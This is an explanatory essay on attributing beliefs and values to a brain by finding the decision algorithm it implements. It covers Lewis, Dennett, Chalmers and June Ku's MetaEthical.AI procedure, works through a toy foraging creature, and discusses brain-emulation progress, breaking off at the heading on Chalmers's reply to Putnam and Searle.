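# Attributing beliefs and values to a brain by finding the decision algorithm it runs

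## Reading beliefs and values from a physical description

Radical interpretation is the task of working out what someone believes, wants and means from evidence that does not already mention beliefs, wants or meanings. The American philosopher Donald Davidson introduced the term in 1973. A year later, David Lewis gave the task a more general form, which was to derive a person's mind from a complete physical description of that person. Since 2019, June Ku, who researches metaethics, has worked out an exact procedure for a version of Lewis's task. Ku starts from a complete causal description of a brain, looks for the decision algorithm that the brain runs, and takes the brain's beliefs and values from that algorithm. A decision algorithm is a formal description of an agent's degrees of belief, its preferences, and the rules by which it updates its beliefs and makes choices.

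Nobody has such a description of any brain. Ku assumes one, along with unlimited computing power, to say what would make an attribution of beliefs correct. Practical methods could then try to approximate the answer. Ku wants the answer as part of a proposal for giving an AI an ethical goal, but the question is older than the proposal and does not depend on it.

### Karl as a physical system

In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) imagined an interpreter who knows everything about a man named Karl as a physical system but nothing about him as a person. The interpreter knows how Karl moves, what light and sound he absorbs, the masses and charges of his particles, and his whole physical history. Lewis counted causal and counterfactual dependences as physical facts, so the interpreter also knows what would have happened if things had gone differently. The interpreter has to work out Karl's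 beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his sentences from these facts.

Lewis asked "how do the facts determine these facts?", not how anyone could find them out, and the all-knowing interpreter is only a way to dramatise that question. He assumed that two people who are physically alike in every respect cannot differ in what they believe or want. So if the physical facts don't settle what Karl believes, nothing else does.

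Inferring a person's beliefs and desires from physical facts requires principles that connect them. Lewis took these principles from common sense, from what everyone tacitly knows about how beliefs and desires normally relate to each other, to perception and to action. He listed six, four of which concern the speech of Karl, the person being interpreted, and what it means. Of the other two, the principle of charity requires the interpreter to credit Karl, roughly, with the beliefs and desires he ought to have. The Rationalization Principle requires that Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what his body does.

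The causal part of the description matters most for what follows. A causal model is a set of variables with rules for how each depends on others, including what happens when someone changes one of them from outside, which is called an intervention. In *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* (2019), an outline of the procedure, Ku takes the notion of a causal model directly from Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematical theory of causation. For example, a dog that barks whenever a visitor presses the doorbell may be reacting to the bell or to the click of the button, and a record of ordinary visits is consistent with both explanations. If someone rings the bell with a loose wire, without pressing the button, and the dog barks, the bell is causing the barking. A causal model of a brain contains the answers to all questions of this kind, such as what one group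 of cells would do if a surgeon stimulated another.

When the variables describe a system's state at each moment, the rules define its transition function, which takes the current state and input and returns the next state. A coin-operated turnstile has a very short transition function. A coin unlocks the turnstile if it is locked, a push through it locks it again, and any other combination of state and input changes nothing. A brain's transition function has the same form but vastly more entries.

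A system's policy specifies what it would do in each situation, including situations that never come up. It doesn't describe the mechanism that produces the behaviour, so a turnstile with a mechanical ratchet and one with an electronic lock can have the same policy even though almost nothing inside them is alike.

### Why behaviour alone is not enough

Lewis used "behaviour" to mean bare movement, such as the path Karl's fingers trace. Signing a check doesn't count, because describing Karl as signing already assumes something about what he intends. The Rationalization Principle has to link these movements to Karl's beliefs and desires, and Lewis made it exact with decision theory, the mathematics of rational choice.

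Decision theory describes an agent with two sets of numbers. A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. A utility function gives numbers that represent how strongly the agent prefers outcomes; its zero and its unit are arbitrary, as they are on a temperature scale. The expected utility of an act *a* is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes *o*, with each outcome weighted by the agent's credence that the act will lead to it:

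$$EU(a)=\sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\,U(o)$$

Under Lewis's principle, the interpreter must ascribe credences and utilities to Karl that give each of his actions at least as much expected utility as anything else he could have done at the time.

This constraint still leaves a lot open. Suppose a man walks past a well on a hot day. He may not be thirsty, or he may think the well is dry. Say the effort of stopping is equivalent to losing 2 units of utility. If he is parched, a drink might be worth 10 to him, but if his credence that the well holds any water is only 0.1, the expected benefit of stopping is 0.1 × 10 = 1. That is less than 2, so he walks on. A second man is certain that the well is full but is hardly thirsty, so a drink is worth 1 to him. His expected benefit is 1 × 1 = 1, and he walks on too. Moving the well closer would not help an observer tell them apart, because both men will stop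 once the effort drops below 1 and neither will stop while it is above 1. They follow the same policy at every distance, even though their beliefs and desires are quite different.

A better test is to offer each man a drink from a flask, because the parched one will give far more for it. But the observer can conclude that he is thirstier only by assuming that both men believe the flask is full. Given enough choices among gambles, decision theorists can often separate credences from utilities mathematically, but they have to assume that the chooser is coherent, because his movements alone don't establish it.

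Daniel Dennett (1971) wrote in *Intentional Systems* that "ascriptions of beliefs and desires must be interdependent". He saw only a few ways to anchor them: what the creature needs to survive, the regularities in its behaviour, and the assumption that evolution has designed it well. He also noticed that when a prediction about someone fails, people first suppose that the person had not heard, or wanted something else, and only much later that he is irrational. This habit can preserve almost any attribution, so an interpreter who relies on it needs some other check.

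Davidson found the same problem in interpreting speech. Gross's *Davidson, first-person authority, and the evidence for semantics* describes his evidence as which sentences a speaker holds true, or prefers true, in what circumstances. Suppose a villager accepts a sentence unfamiliar to us whenever dark clouds gather. The sentence may mean that rain is coming, or that the gods are angry, if he takes clouds as a sign of their anger. Different pairings of meaning and belief fit the same evidence, as different pairings of belief and desire did in the example of the well. In *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974), Davidson argued that the interpreter must work out meaning and belief together, using decision theory as a guide.

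Lewis treated Davidson's problem as one part of his own and suspected that it might be severely indeterminate by itself. He thought it put too much weight on language and too little on the beliefs that people show by what they do. He preferred to work out Karl's beliefs and desires first, from all of Karl's behaviour and his history of evidence, treating speech as just more movement, and to work out what Karl's words mean afterwards. Ku's procedure follows an order closer to Lewis's, since it starts from the causal workings of a brain and gives speech no special place.

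### Role and content

Lewis's description of Karl includes the causes inside him as well as his movements, and the two men at the well presumably differ in those causes. To use that difference, an interpreter needs to know what would make an inner state a belief. One answer is functionalism, which holds that a state is a belief because of its role, meaning what causes it, what it causes, and how it combines with other states. A train ticket is a bookmark if it keeps the reader's place. Similarly, suppose a man's brain has a state that sends him to the well when he is thirsty and fades when he sees the bucket come up dry. On this view, that state is his belief that the well holds water, whatever it consists of physically.

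For Lewis, the roles came from the common-sense principles. Something counts as a person's system of beliefs and desires if it more or less conforms to those principles. Elliott (2023), in *Radical Misinterpretation*, a defence of Lewis against common misreadings, points out that Lewis never required ideal rationality. Decision theory describes a standard that people would like to meet but usually miss, and the common-sense view is only that they come close enough.

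Lewis later found his own question too individualistic. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), he argued that a state's role is the one it normally plays in things of a given kind. For example, a certain hardware state of the Texas Instruments 58C pocket calculator is the state of having a particular number stored in register 17 because of what it does in 58Cs generally. This remains true in a defective unit, where the state may do something else. Likewise, Karl might desire fame even though nobody who studied Karl alone would say so. Ku, like Lewis in 1974, matches each brain to its own algorithm, so a state that plays an unusual role in one brain gets an unusual interpretation there. Whether that is a flaw depends on how persuasive one finds the calculator example. Lewis himself felt some sympathy for the opposite view, since it seems odd that Karl's desires should depend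 on what happens in other people's heads.

An interpreter may know a state's role in the algorithm without yet knowing what the state is about. Similarly, an accountant who opens a ledger in a script she cannot read can discover that the third column is always the sum of the first two, and that the last figure on each page reappears at the top of the next, without learning whether the entries count goats or sacks of grain. Ku distinguishes a mental state's syntax, which is its place in the algorithm, from its content, which is what the state is about. The procedure determines the syntax first and then the content.

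According to Elliott, Lewis thought of contents as labels that an interpreter assigns to states to keep track of their roles, much as numbers label temperatures. If one system of beliefs and desires normally causes more coffee-seeking than another, the interpreter describes it with a higher utility for getting coffee. On this view, there is no further question about how the internal state represents coffee. Ku separates a state's content from its role, and so has to answer that question.

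### What there is to find

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett approached belief through prediction, describing three ways to predict a chess-playing computer's next move. An opponent who takes the physical stance uses the laws of physics to trace the currents through the machine, which is possible in principle but hopeless in practice. An opponent who takes the design stance assumes that the machine functions as its makers intended and works out the move from its program. An opponent who takes the intentional stance treats the machine as a rational agent, asks what information and goals it has, and expects the best move given both. Dennett thought the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for the physical and design stances to be of much use to an opponent.

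At that point Dennett declined to say that the computer really had beliefs, and claimed only that ascribing them gives good predictions. Ten years later, in *True Believers* (1981), he went further and argued that any system for which the intentional stance gives many reliable predictions is a believer in the fullest sense. He also granted that the stance helps somewhat in predicting thermostats, clams and even lightning, so a little predictive success is easy to achieve.

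Philosophers disagree about what we describe when we attribute beliefs and desires to someone. Functionalist realists expect the brain to contain states that play the roles of belief and desire, and hold that those states are the person's beliefs and desires. Dennett compared realism about belief to the view that whether someone has a virus is a plain fact about the inside of their body. Interpretivists hold that to have a belief is to be someone whom a good interpreter would describe as having it. Dennett compared this view to asking whether someone has style or talent, where the answer depends partly on the asker's interests. Eliminativists hold that common-sense talk of beliefs and desires is a failed theory and that nothing in the brain corresponds to it, even if such talk is useful.

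Dennett claimed to be both a realist and an interpretivist. He held that belief is an objective matter, but that only someone who adopts the intentional stance can discern it. Readers often class Lewis as an interpretivist too, but Elliott considers this a myth. Ku sides with the functionalists. On this view, physical states that play the right role are beliefs and desires, and are as real as anything else. Ku also argues against eliminativism about consciousness. If an interpreter can, with some corrections, read people as often speaking the truth, then it takes a compelling reason to read them as speaking falsely nearly all the time. The same argument applies to beliefs and desires. An eliminativist can reply that people have been wrong about whole subjects before, such as witches.

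The dispute matters when two attributions fit all the evidence and all the principles equally well. An interpretivist can accept that there is nothing more to find, and an eliminativist never expected to find anything more. In 1974 Lewis conceded that Karl's mind may be indeterminate where no attribution fits perfectly and several compromises are equally good. But he refused to believe that two different attributions could both fit perfectly. He said that a proof that the known constraints allow this would show that some constraint was still missing. In the 1983 postscripts he added that if several schemes of interpretation tie for best, Karl's attitudes are indeterminate wherever the schemes conflict.

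Ku turned the functionalist answer into a search with stated criteria by combining Dennett's stance with the philosopher David Chalmers's account of computation. Chalmers (2012), in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, written in 1993, holds that a physical system implements a computation when the system's causal structure mirrors the computation's formal structure. This condition concerns the system's internal workings, which may differ between the two men at the well. But it does not pick out a mind. Chalmers stressed that one object implements many computations at once, such as a text editor and a clock on a desktop computer, and that no single one is "the" computation it performs. Dennett's stance narrows the choice to descriptions of the system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires.

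Ku therefore looks for a decision algorithm that the brain implements in Chalmers's sense, with credences and preferences in place of bare causal states. Many algorithms may qualify. In *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* (2019), the post that introduced the project, Ku chooses among them based on isomorphism with the brain's causal processes, compression of its behaviour, and charity.

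## How the procedure runs, from causal model to decision algorithm

Ku wrote the procedure as a computer program in setlX. In *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment*, Ku explains the choice of this language, which few people know but whose statements have clear meanings in set theory. Code left less room for vagueness than philosophical prose, and the compiler could check it for errors. Ku apologised for not writing the theory in English and later released an English outline.

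No brain is small enough to follow through the procedure by hand, but an imaginary creature with five internal states is.

### A creature with two feeding sites

The creature feeds at two sites, one on the left and one on the right. The rich site has food on 80% of visits and the poor site has food on 20%. The same site is always the rich one, but nothing marks it.

The creature has a register, a counter that holds a whole number *n* from −2 to 2. The creature goes left if *n* is at least 0 and right otherwise. Finding food on the left or an empty site on the right is evidence that the left site is rich, and adds 1 to the register. Finding an empty site on the left or food on the right subtracts 1. The register can't go past either limit, so a creature at 2 that finds more food on the left stays at 2.

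This description doesn't mention beliefs or desires. One candidate reading adds them by taking *n* to encode the creature's credence that the left site is rich, with a utility of 1 for food and 0 for no food. The credence is

$$P(\text{left is rich})=\frac{4^{n}}{1+4^{n}}$$

The 4 comes from Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a credence when evidence arrives. Food on the left has a probability of 0.8 if the left site is rich and 0.2 if it is poor, so finding food there multiplies the odds that left is rich by 0.8/0.2 = 4. An empty site on the right also multiplies the odds by 4, while an empty site on the left or food on the right each divides them by 4. If the creature starts with even odds and sees *n* more pieces of evidence for left than against it, its odds should be 4ⁿ to 1, which matches the credence above.

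If *p* is the credence that left is rich, going left has an expected utility of 0.8*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*), or 0.2 + 0.6*p*. Going right has an expected utility of 0.8 − 0.6*p*. The whole creature then fits in a small table:

| Register *n* | Credence that left is rich | Expected utility of left | Expected utility of right | Goes | Next *n*, evidence for left | Next *n*, evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
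| −2 | 0.059 | 0.235 | 0.765 | right | −1 | −2 |
| −1 | 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.68 | right | 0 | −2 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | left | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.32 | left | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.941 | 0.765 | 0.235 | left | 2 | 1 |

On this reading, the creature never picks the worse site. At 0 the sites tie, and it goes left.

The reading fits less well at the ends of the register. When the register is at 2, another find on the left should raise the creature's credence from 16/17 to 64/65, or about 0.985, but the register can't go any higher. The candidate algorithm must therefore keep the odds between 1 to 16 and 16 to 1. This limit can make the creature lose information. Suppose the register starts at 0 and the creature sees three pieces of evidence for left and then one against. Bayes' theorem gives a credence of 0.941, but the register went up to 2, stuck there, and came back to 1, so the creature's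 credence is only 0.8.

### The input

The input to Ku's procedure is a causal Markov model of the brain. In the creature's model, the variables are its register, the site it visits and whether it finds food there. Halpern and Piermont (2024), who also follow Pearl, write the rules that relate the variables as equations. One of the creature's equations gives the site from the register, and another gives the register's next value from its current value, the site and whether the creature finds food.

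"Markov" normally means that a system's next state depends only on its present state and input. The creature meets this condition because a register at 1 behaves the same way after one visit or a hundred, so one set of equations can cover every step. Repeating them produces an ordinary causal model of the creature's whole life, with a separate register variable for each visit. In *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, Ku introduces the Markov model as a convenient way to generate a causal model.

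The equations also cover interventions. If an experimenter sets the register to −2, the creature goes right, even if it has found food on the left all its life. Ku's procedure uses a brain's responses to all possible inputs, so a recording of what the brain did over some period would not be enough, however detailed it was.

A causal model of this kind has no special place for goals or choices. In *Settable Systems*, White and Chalak (2009) extended Pearl's framework to include optimisation, equilibrium and learning. Ku leaves the causal model as it is and puts goals and choices in a second description, the decision algorithm.

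Someone must first choose the causal model's variables. Ku asks for a "low-level" model, which suggests cells or molecules rather than whole brain regions, but the procedure does not determine the right level. In reply to a question about the outline, Ku said that this first version takes the world's ontology, the inventory of things in it, as given. An oracle might supply it, or an AI might have inferred it.

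### Candidates and the implementation map

A candidate must have the mathematical form of a decision algorithm. Ku defines this form as a tuple, an ordered list of components. Ku's summary on the online forum LessWrong reproduces only the top levels of a longer outline and omits the list of components. Ku's posts do mention credences and preferences, and they distinguish a first-order utility function from a higher-order one.

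The first-order utility function concerns what to do, and the higher-order one contains the agent's standards for what to value or how to decide. A woman's decision about whether to accept a dinner invitation is a first-order output. If she decides that she should care less about what her neighbours think, that is a higher-order output, because it changes the preferences behind her later choices.

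The creature's algorithm needs only the simpler parts. Its possible states are the five credences, and its utility function gives food a value of 1. Its update rule multiplies or divides the odds by 4, within the limits. Its choice rule picks the site with the higher expected utility, or the left site in a tie. Nothing the creature does can change what it wants, so the algorithm has no higher-order outputs.

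The implementation map connects the two descriptions. For the creature, it takes each value of *n* to the matching credence in the table. For a brain, it would presumably take huge numbers of physical states to the same decision state, because moving one molecule does not normally change what a person believes or values.

Ku requires that two routes from a brain state always lead to the same result. An interpreter can let the brain take its next step and then translate the new state, or translate first and let the algorithm take the step. If *T* is the brain's transition function, *A* is one step of the algorithm and *f* is the map, the requirement for a state *s* and an input *i* is roughly

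$$f(T(s,i))=A(f(s),i)$$

Suppose the creature finds food on the left when its register is at 0. The register moves to 1, which translates to a credence of 0.8. If we translate first and then update, 0 becomes a credence of 0.5, or odds of 1 to 1. The update rule multiplies the odds by 4, and the resulting odds of 4 to 1 are also a credence of 0.8. There are ten such checks, one for each combination of five states and two kinds of evidence, and the candidate passes all of them. Without the limits on the odds, it would fail two, one at each end of the register.

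Passing these checks does not make the reading correct. On another candidate reading, *n* measures how much the creature likes the left site, and the creature has no beliefs about food. This liking rises and falls exactly as the register does, so this reading passes too.

### Ranking what passes

Ku's outline lists several more requirements, which rank the remaining candidates. The algorithm should compress the brain's transition function, which for the creature means describing the ten transitions in fewer bits than it takes to list them. The algorithm's credences should also be coherent, so if the creature has a credence of 0.8 that the left site is rich, it should have a credence of 0.2 that the right one is. Ku extends this requirement to causal models that the brain itself represents. A person who thinks a doorbell makes a dog bark should expect barking when someone rings the bell with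 a loose wire.

The algorithm should also be instrumentally rational, meaning the agent chooses what best serves its utilities. Ku applies this to both levels, so the woman with the neighbours should revise her values according to her own standards. Coherence and instrumental rationality make up most of what Ku elsewhere calls charity.

Finally, the algorithm should be ambitious, meaning that it explains as much of the brain as possible. A candidate that covered only the creature's choice between sites, and ignored how its register changes, would be short and easy to make rational but would leave most of the creature unexplained.

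These requirements can conflict. Covering more of a brain usually takes a longer algorithm, and a more accurate account of someone's mistakes may make them look less rational. Ku selects the algorithm that "best satisfies" the whole list, but the posted outline doesn't include weights for the requirements. Two people who accept the list could therefore still disagree about which algorithm to select.

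The procedure outputs one decision algorithm with its implementation map. If it selects the credence reading, an interpreter who finds the register at 1 can look up the creature's state and report a credence of 0.8. Ku determines the credence's content (here, that it is about the left site) in a separate stage.

Ku uses the result to define a brain's "rational utility function", the utility function its decision algorithm would arrive at if it decided better by its own higher-order standards, without distortion from things like noise and bias. A social welfare function, a rule for combining many people's utilities into one ranking, then turns the rational utility functions of all the brains into an ethical goal for an AI.

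### What it would take to compute

When Ku published the code, a commenter predicted that it would contain steps that nobody knows how to carry out. Ku asked readers to point to one. The only quantity in the program that Ku knew no computer could calculate was Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. A computer would have to rule out every shorter program to find it, but some may run forever, and there is no general way to tell which. Ku suggested replacing it with a finite approximation. For instance, one could count only programs that finish within a fixed number of steps.

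Ku thought that the rest should be computable, though the computation required might be "super-duper exponentially exponential". A system with *N* parts that can each be on or off has 2 to the power *N* states. A map from those states to just two decision states picks one of the two for each state, so the number of possible maps is 2 raised to the power of the number of states, which is an exponential of an exponential. Five parts allow about 4.3 billion maps, and ten parts allow about 10³⁰⁸. The nematode worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons. Even if each were only an on/off switch, they would have about 8 × 10⁹⁰ joint states, already more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

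Code on this scale is hard to test. When Ku wrote, about 42% of the program's procedures had an automated test, generally the easier ones with simple test cases. Ku expected the remaining bugs to be minor. But each test checks one procedure on a small input, so the tests can't show whether the whole program would choose a sensible algorithm, even for something as simple as the foraging creature. Writing the code probably helped the philosophy more than testing it did. Early on, Ku often found that a component that had seemed easy to define needed more philosophical work. These gaps became rarer until Ku could find no more.

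Another commenter compared the project to AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that would need unlimited computing power. Ku had summarised the project as "AIXI for Friendliness". The commenter thought such assumptions made the approach "practically unworkable", though it might still serve as a model of the ideal. Another reader was sure a limited version using rough models could work.

Ku answered the worry about practicality most directly in the discussion of a later talk (Ku 2021, *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong*). A commenter proposed inferring people's preferences from all sorts of data about them, without reading a brain. Ku agreed that a scaled-down AI might well do this in practice, but said it would still need an accurate concept of what its guesses were supposed to approximate. Similarly, a farmer can estimate the area of a field by pacing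 its sides, but we can judge the estimate only because "area" has a definition.

This is a fair defence of having a definition, but it helps less in judging an approximation, because nobody can calculate the exact answer for a brain and check the approximation against it, as a surveyor can check the farmer's figure. At best, researchers could test approximate methods against exact answers on systems about as small as the foraging creature, and hope that a method that does well there also does well on brains.

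The same commenter raised a deeper problem about the procedure's purpose. Someone with complete knowledge of a brain and unlimited computing power could predict its behavior from Dennett's physical stance alone, without needing beliefs and desires. The commenter therefore asked, if Ku prefers one attribution because it is a better explanation, "better explanation for whom?" The commenter wanted such a predictor to model people using those people's own standards of what counts as a belief or a desire.

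Ku's requirements can be seen as an attempt to write down such standards. They rank attributions by features such as coherence, which do not depend on what the predictor finds useful. But they are still one philosopher's list, and Ku described the program as a scaffold in which someone who rejects one component could substitute another theory.

### How much of the input exists

Ku imagined an oracle that supplied the causal model, and agreed that a whole brain emulation would probably work too. An emulation is a computer simulation detailed enough to reproduce how a particular brain works. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) divides the work of building one into recording neural activity, mapping the connections between neurons, and simulating the brain.

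Fruit flies have attracted the most attention in 2026. The Janelia research campus, with some help from Google, released a connectome, or wiring map, of a male fly's central nervous system, covering about 166,700 neurons (Popular AI, 2026, *Fruit fly brain AI is real*). Earlier in the year, the startup Eon Systems claimed to have connected a complete emulation of a fly's brain to a simulated body. The emulation has over 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to each other, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. Eon had published the code for the brain but not the part that connects it to the body.

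The brain model comes from a 2024 *Nature* paper by Philip Shiu and colleagues. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* quotes one of its main results. When Shiu's team activated the model's sugar-sensing or water-sensing neurons, the model accurately predicted which other neurons respond to tastes and which ones the fly needs in order to start feeding. Ku's input has to contain facts like this about what happens when someone intervenes on part of a brain. But this result covers one small circuit, and Ku's procedure needs the same information about the whole brain.

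A wiring map alone doesn't provide the causal model, because it leaves out much of how the neurons behave. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) point out that many biological parameters of the fly's nervous system and body are still unknown. Researchers often fill these gaps with deep reinforcement learning, which adjusts an artificial neural network by trial and error until the simulated animal moves like a real one. To show the danger of this, the team connected the wiring of a *C. elegans* worm to a simulated fly's body and trained a network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The result walked much like a fly, although worms have no legs and the two species are only distantly related.

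Given this hybrid as input, Ku's procedure would return a decision algorithm that belongs to no animal. The hybrid's walk would not reveal the error, because the movements are right and only the mechanism is wrong. The same caution applies to the videos of simulated flies that spread online after the release of the male connectome. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined how people had made them and concluded that nobody has uploaded a fly. In one video, a fly appears to play a video game in which players slash at blocks in time to music. Its maker admitted that the system was overtrained on a single track. The system also makes little use of what the fly sees.

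Mammals are much further off. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate for mapping a mouse's 70 million neurons. Imaging would cost $200–300 million, paying people to check the traced connections would add $7–21 billion, and the project might take 17 years. The essay's author, who also worked on a report about emulation, now thinks about five years and $100 million could be enough. Researchers can swell brain tissue to twenty times its normal size so that light microscopes can image it, colour individual neurons to tell them apart, and leave much of the checking to software. The author expects a human emulation in the next few decades.

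A human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons, about 1,200 times as many as a mouse's. The mouse figures also cover only a map of its connections, whereas Ku's input would have to include how each neuron responds to every combination of signals, even those that occur only when an experimenter imposes them.

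## Matching an algorithm to the brain's causal processes (isomorphism)

A brain's decision algorithm has to mirror the way the brain's states cause one another. Ku's test for this, from *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, is the condition that the creature's ten transitions passed earlier, with *T* for a step of the brain, *A* for a step of the algorithm and *f* for the implementation map:

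$$f(T(s,i))=A(f(s),i)\quad\text{for every state } s \text{ and every input } i$$

"Every state" includes states that the brain will never enter, so a candidate that matches only the brain's actual history does not pass.

### Maps that merge states

In mathematics, an isomorphism is a match that works in both directions, but Ku's condition requires a match in only one direction. Suppose the foraging creature's register consists of four on/off switches, and *n* is the number of switches that are on, minus 2. Evidence for the left site turns a switch on, and evidence against it turns one off. The switches have 16 possible arrangements, but *n* has only five values. The map gives a credence for every arrangement, but it takes all six arrangements with exactly two switches on to 0.5, so we can't work out the arrangement from that credence. Mathematicians call a one-way match like this a homomorphism.

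A map can merge two states only if they behave alike from then on. Suppose a simpler algorithm for the creature recorded only which site it prefers. Register values 0 and 1 would both become "prefers left". But evidence against the left site moves the register from 0 to −1, where the creature prefers right, and from 1 to 0, where it still prefers left. No rule for updating "prefers left" can give both results.

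Merging any two register values forces us to merge all five. If 1 and 2 share a state, then 0 and 1 must too, because evidence against the left site turns 1 into 0 and 2 into 1. The same step then merges −1 with 0, and −2 with −1. Any other pair becomes 1 and 2 after enough evidence for the left site. The creature can therefore match an algorithm that uses five states or one state, but nothing in between. A single-state algorithm never changes and passes the test trivially, which is one reason Ku also requires ambition.

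### Near misses

Eight of the creature's ten transitions agree exactly with Bayes' theorem. The other two do not, because they occur at the ends of the register, which can't move the credence as far as the theorem requires. If the match must be exact, the creature therefore runs only the version of Bayes' theorem with limited odds.

The creature follows Bayes' theorem in eight of the table's ten rows, but the exceptions come up often. If the left site is the rich one, 80% of the evidence favours left whichever site the creature visits. In the long run, the register is then at 2 on about 75% of visits, and on about 60% of visits the creature gets evidence that the register cannot record. But the error in the credence is small (0.941 instead of 0.985), and the creature goes left either way. So the creature is close to Bayes' theorem if we count rows or compare choices, and far from it if we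 count visits. If we require an exact match, we don't have to choose among these measures, but we also put this creature in the same class as one whose register moves at random.

Another response is to write every deviation into the algorithm, as the version with limited odds does. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a difficulty with this. Suppose part of a neural network registers whether two pictures show the same thing, but one mismatched pair puts it in the state that normally means "same". We would say that the network misrepresents this pair. Yet an algorithm that includes this exception fits the network perfectly, and under that algorithm the network's response is correct. We can call the response a mistake only if we prefer an algorithm that fits slightly less well.

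Geiger and colleagues offer two possible reasons for such a preference. The larger system might treat the response as an error and tend to correct it, or the simpler algorithm might better predict what the system will do next. Nothing in the creature corrects its register, so only the second reason could favour plain Bayes. Ku could also accept the limited odds as part of the algorithm and still count them as a defect when judging how rational the algorithm is.

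### An exact test for belief

Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, worked out the conditions under which a system's internal states behave exactly like beliefs. They start with a machine, which has a set of states, a set of inputs and a possibly random rule for moving between states. An interpretation adds a model, which contains hypotheses about the outside world and the probability of each input under each hypothesis. It also adds a map from the machine's states to credences in those hypotheses.

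The interpretation is consistent if the credences change as Bayes' theorem requires. For hypotheses that stay fixed over time, this means that whenever input *s* can take the machine from state *y* to state *y′*,

$$\psi(h\mid y)\,\phi(s\mid h)=\psi_S(s\mid y)\,\psi(h\mid y')$$

Here *ψ*(*h* | *y*) is the credence in hypothesis *h* that the map assigns to state *y*, and *φ*(*s* | *h*) is the probability of the input if *h* is true. *ψ<sub>S</sub>*(*s* | *y*) is the overall probability that, on this interpretation, the machine assigns to the input before receiving it. Dividing both sides by *ψ<sub>S</sub>*(*s* | *y*) gives Bayes' theorem in its usual form.

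One example is a counter with no upper or lower limit, which tracks how many more inputs of a first kind than of a second it has received. Under one hypothesis, the first kind has a probability of 0.75 and the second 0.25. Under the other hypothesis, these probabilities are swapped. A count of *k* then represents odds of 3 to the power *k* in favor of the first hypothesis, and this interpretation is consistent. With probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the example is the same as the foraging creature with an unlimited register.

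The real creature, with its limits, fails the test. When the register is at 2, further evidence for the left site doesn't change it, so that evidence must leave the credence unchanged too. Since the evidence does bear on the question, Bayes' theorem allows this only if the creature is already certain. A creature that is certain stays certain after any evidence it had thought possible, so 1 must stand for the same certainty as 2, and so must every other register value. Under the only consistent interpretation that keeps the 80% and 20% sites, the creature believes the same thing throughout its life.

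A different model does allow the creature's beliefs to change. In it, the creature assumes that a single visit reveals which site is rich, so evidence for the left site can appear only if left is rich. Register values 1 and 2 then mean certainty that left is rich, −1 and −2 mean certainty that right is, and 0 means even odds. When a creature at 1 gets evidence against the left site, it observes something it considered impossible. Bayes' theorem does not cover that case, and Virgo and colleagues allow any credence to follow, including even odds. All ten transitions therefore pass the exact test, which a nearly right reading fails, even though the creature in this model keeps observing things it considered impossible.

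This second reading would fail Ku's condition if the algorithm's state included only the credence, because register values 1 and 2 would then map to the same state even though the same evidence leads to certainty from one value and an undecided credence from the other.

Randomness makes the exact test even more fragile. Virgo and colleagues show that, for a finite machine, the test depends only on which transitions are possible, not on how likely they are. If every state can follow every other under every input, however rarely, the only consistent interpretations assign the same beliefs to every state. So if the register had a one-in-a-billion chance of jumping to a random value after each visit, no consistent interpretation could give even a well-behaved creature changing beliefs. Brains are noisy, so a usable version of the test has to tolerate approximate matches. Virgo and colleagues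 expect similar equations to exist for approximate reasoning but leave them for later work.

Their definition also ignores the machine's surroundings, so a machine can have consistent beliefs that are false. Several interpretations can fit one machine's internal workings equally well. A later paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025), calls the conditions for a consistent interpretation relatively weak. They are weak enough to allow strange models like the one above, although they rule out a plausible model with a small flaw.

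### Rocks and walls

Besides being too strict about small errors, the condition is far too lax if any map is allowed. In *Representation and Reality* (1988), the philosopher Hilary Putnam offered a proof that every ordinary open system implements every finite automaton. An open system is one that its surroundings can affect, such as a rock. A finite automaton is a machine with a finite list of states and rules for moving between them, like the turnstile described earlier.

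Chalmers (1996) sets out Putnam's argument in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* Putnam takes a rock from 12:00 to 12:07 and an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B. The rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because radiation and gravity from its surroundings are always changing it slightly. The range of states it passes through in the first minute is *s*₁, in the second *s*₂, and so on up to *s*₇. Putnam maps *s*₁, *s*₃, *s*₅ and *s*₇ to A, and *s*₂, *s*₄ and *s*₆ to B. Under this map, the rock goes through the sequence ABABABA, just as the automaton does.

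The same trick lets us attribute the creature's beliefs to the rock. Suppose that over seven visits the register reads 0, 1, 2, 2, 1, 0, 1. We can map the rock's first and sixth minutes to a credence of 0.5, its second, fifth and seventh to 0.8, and its third and fourth to 0.941. Under this mapping, the rock matches the creature's credence about the left site at every step.

The philosopher John Searle similarly argued in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990) that the wall behind him implements the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules has the same structure as the program. He concluded that what a thing computes depends on who is describing it. If so, isomorphism could not help establish what anyone really believes.

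### Chalmers's reply

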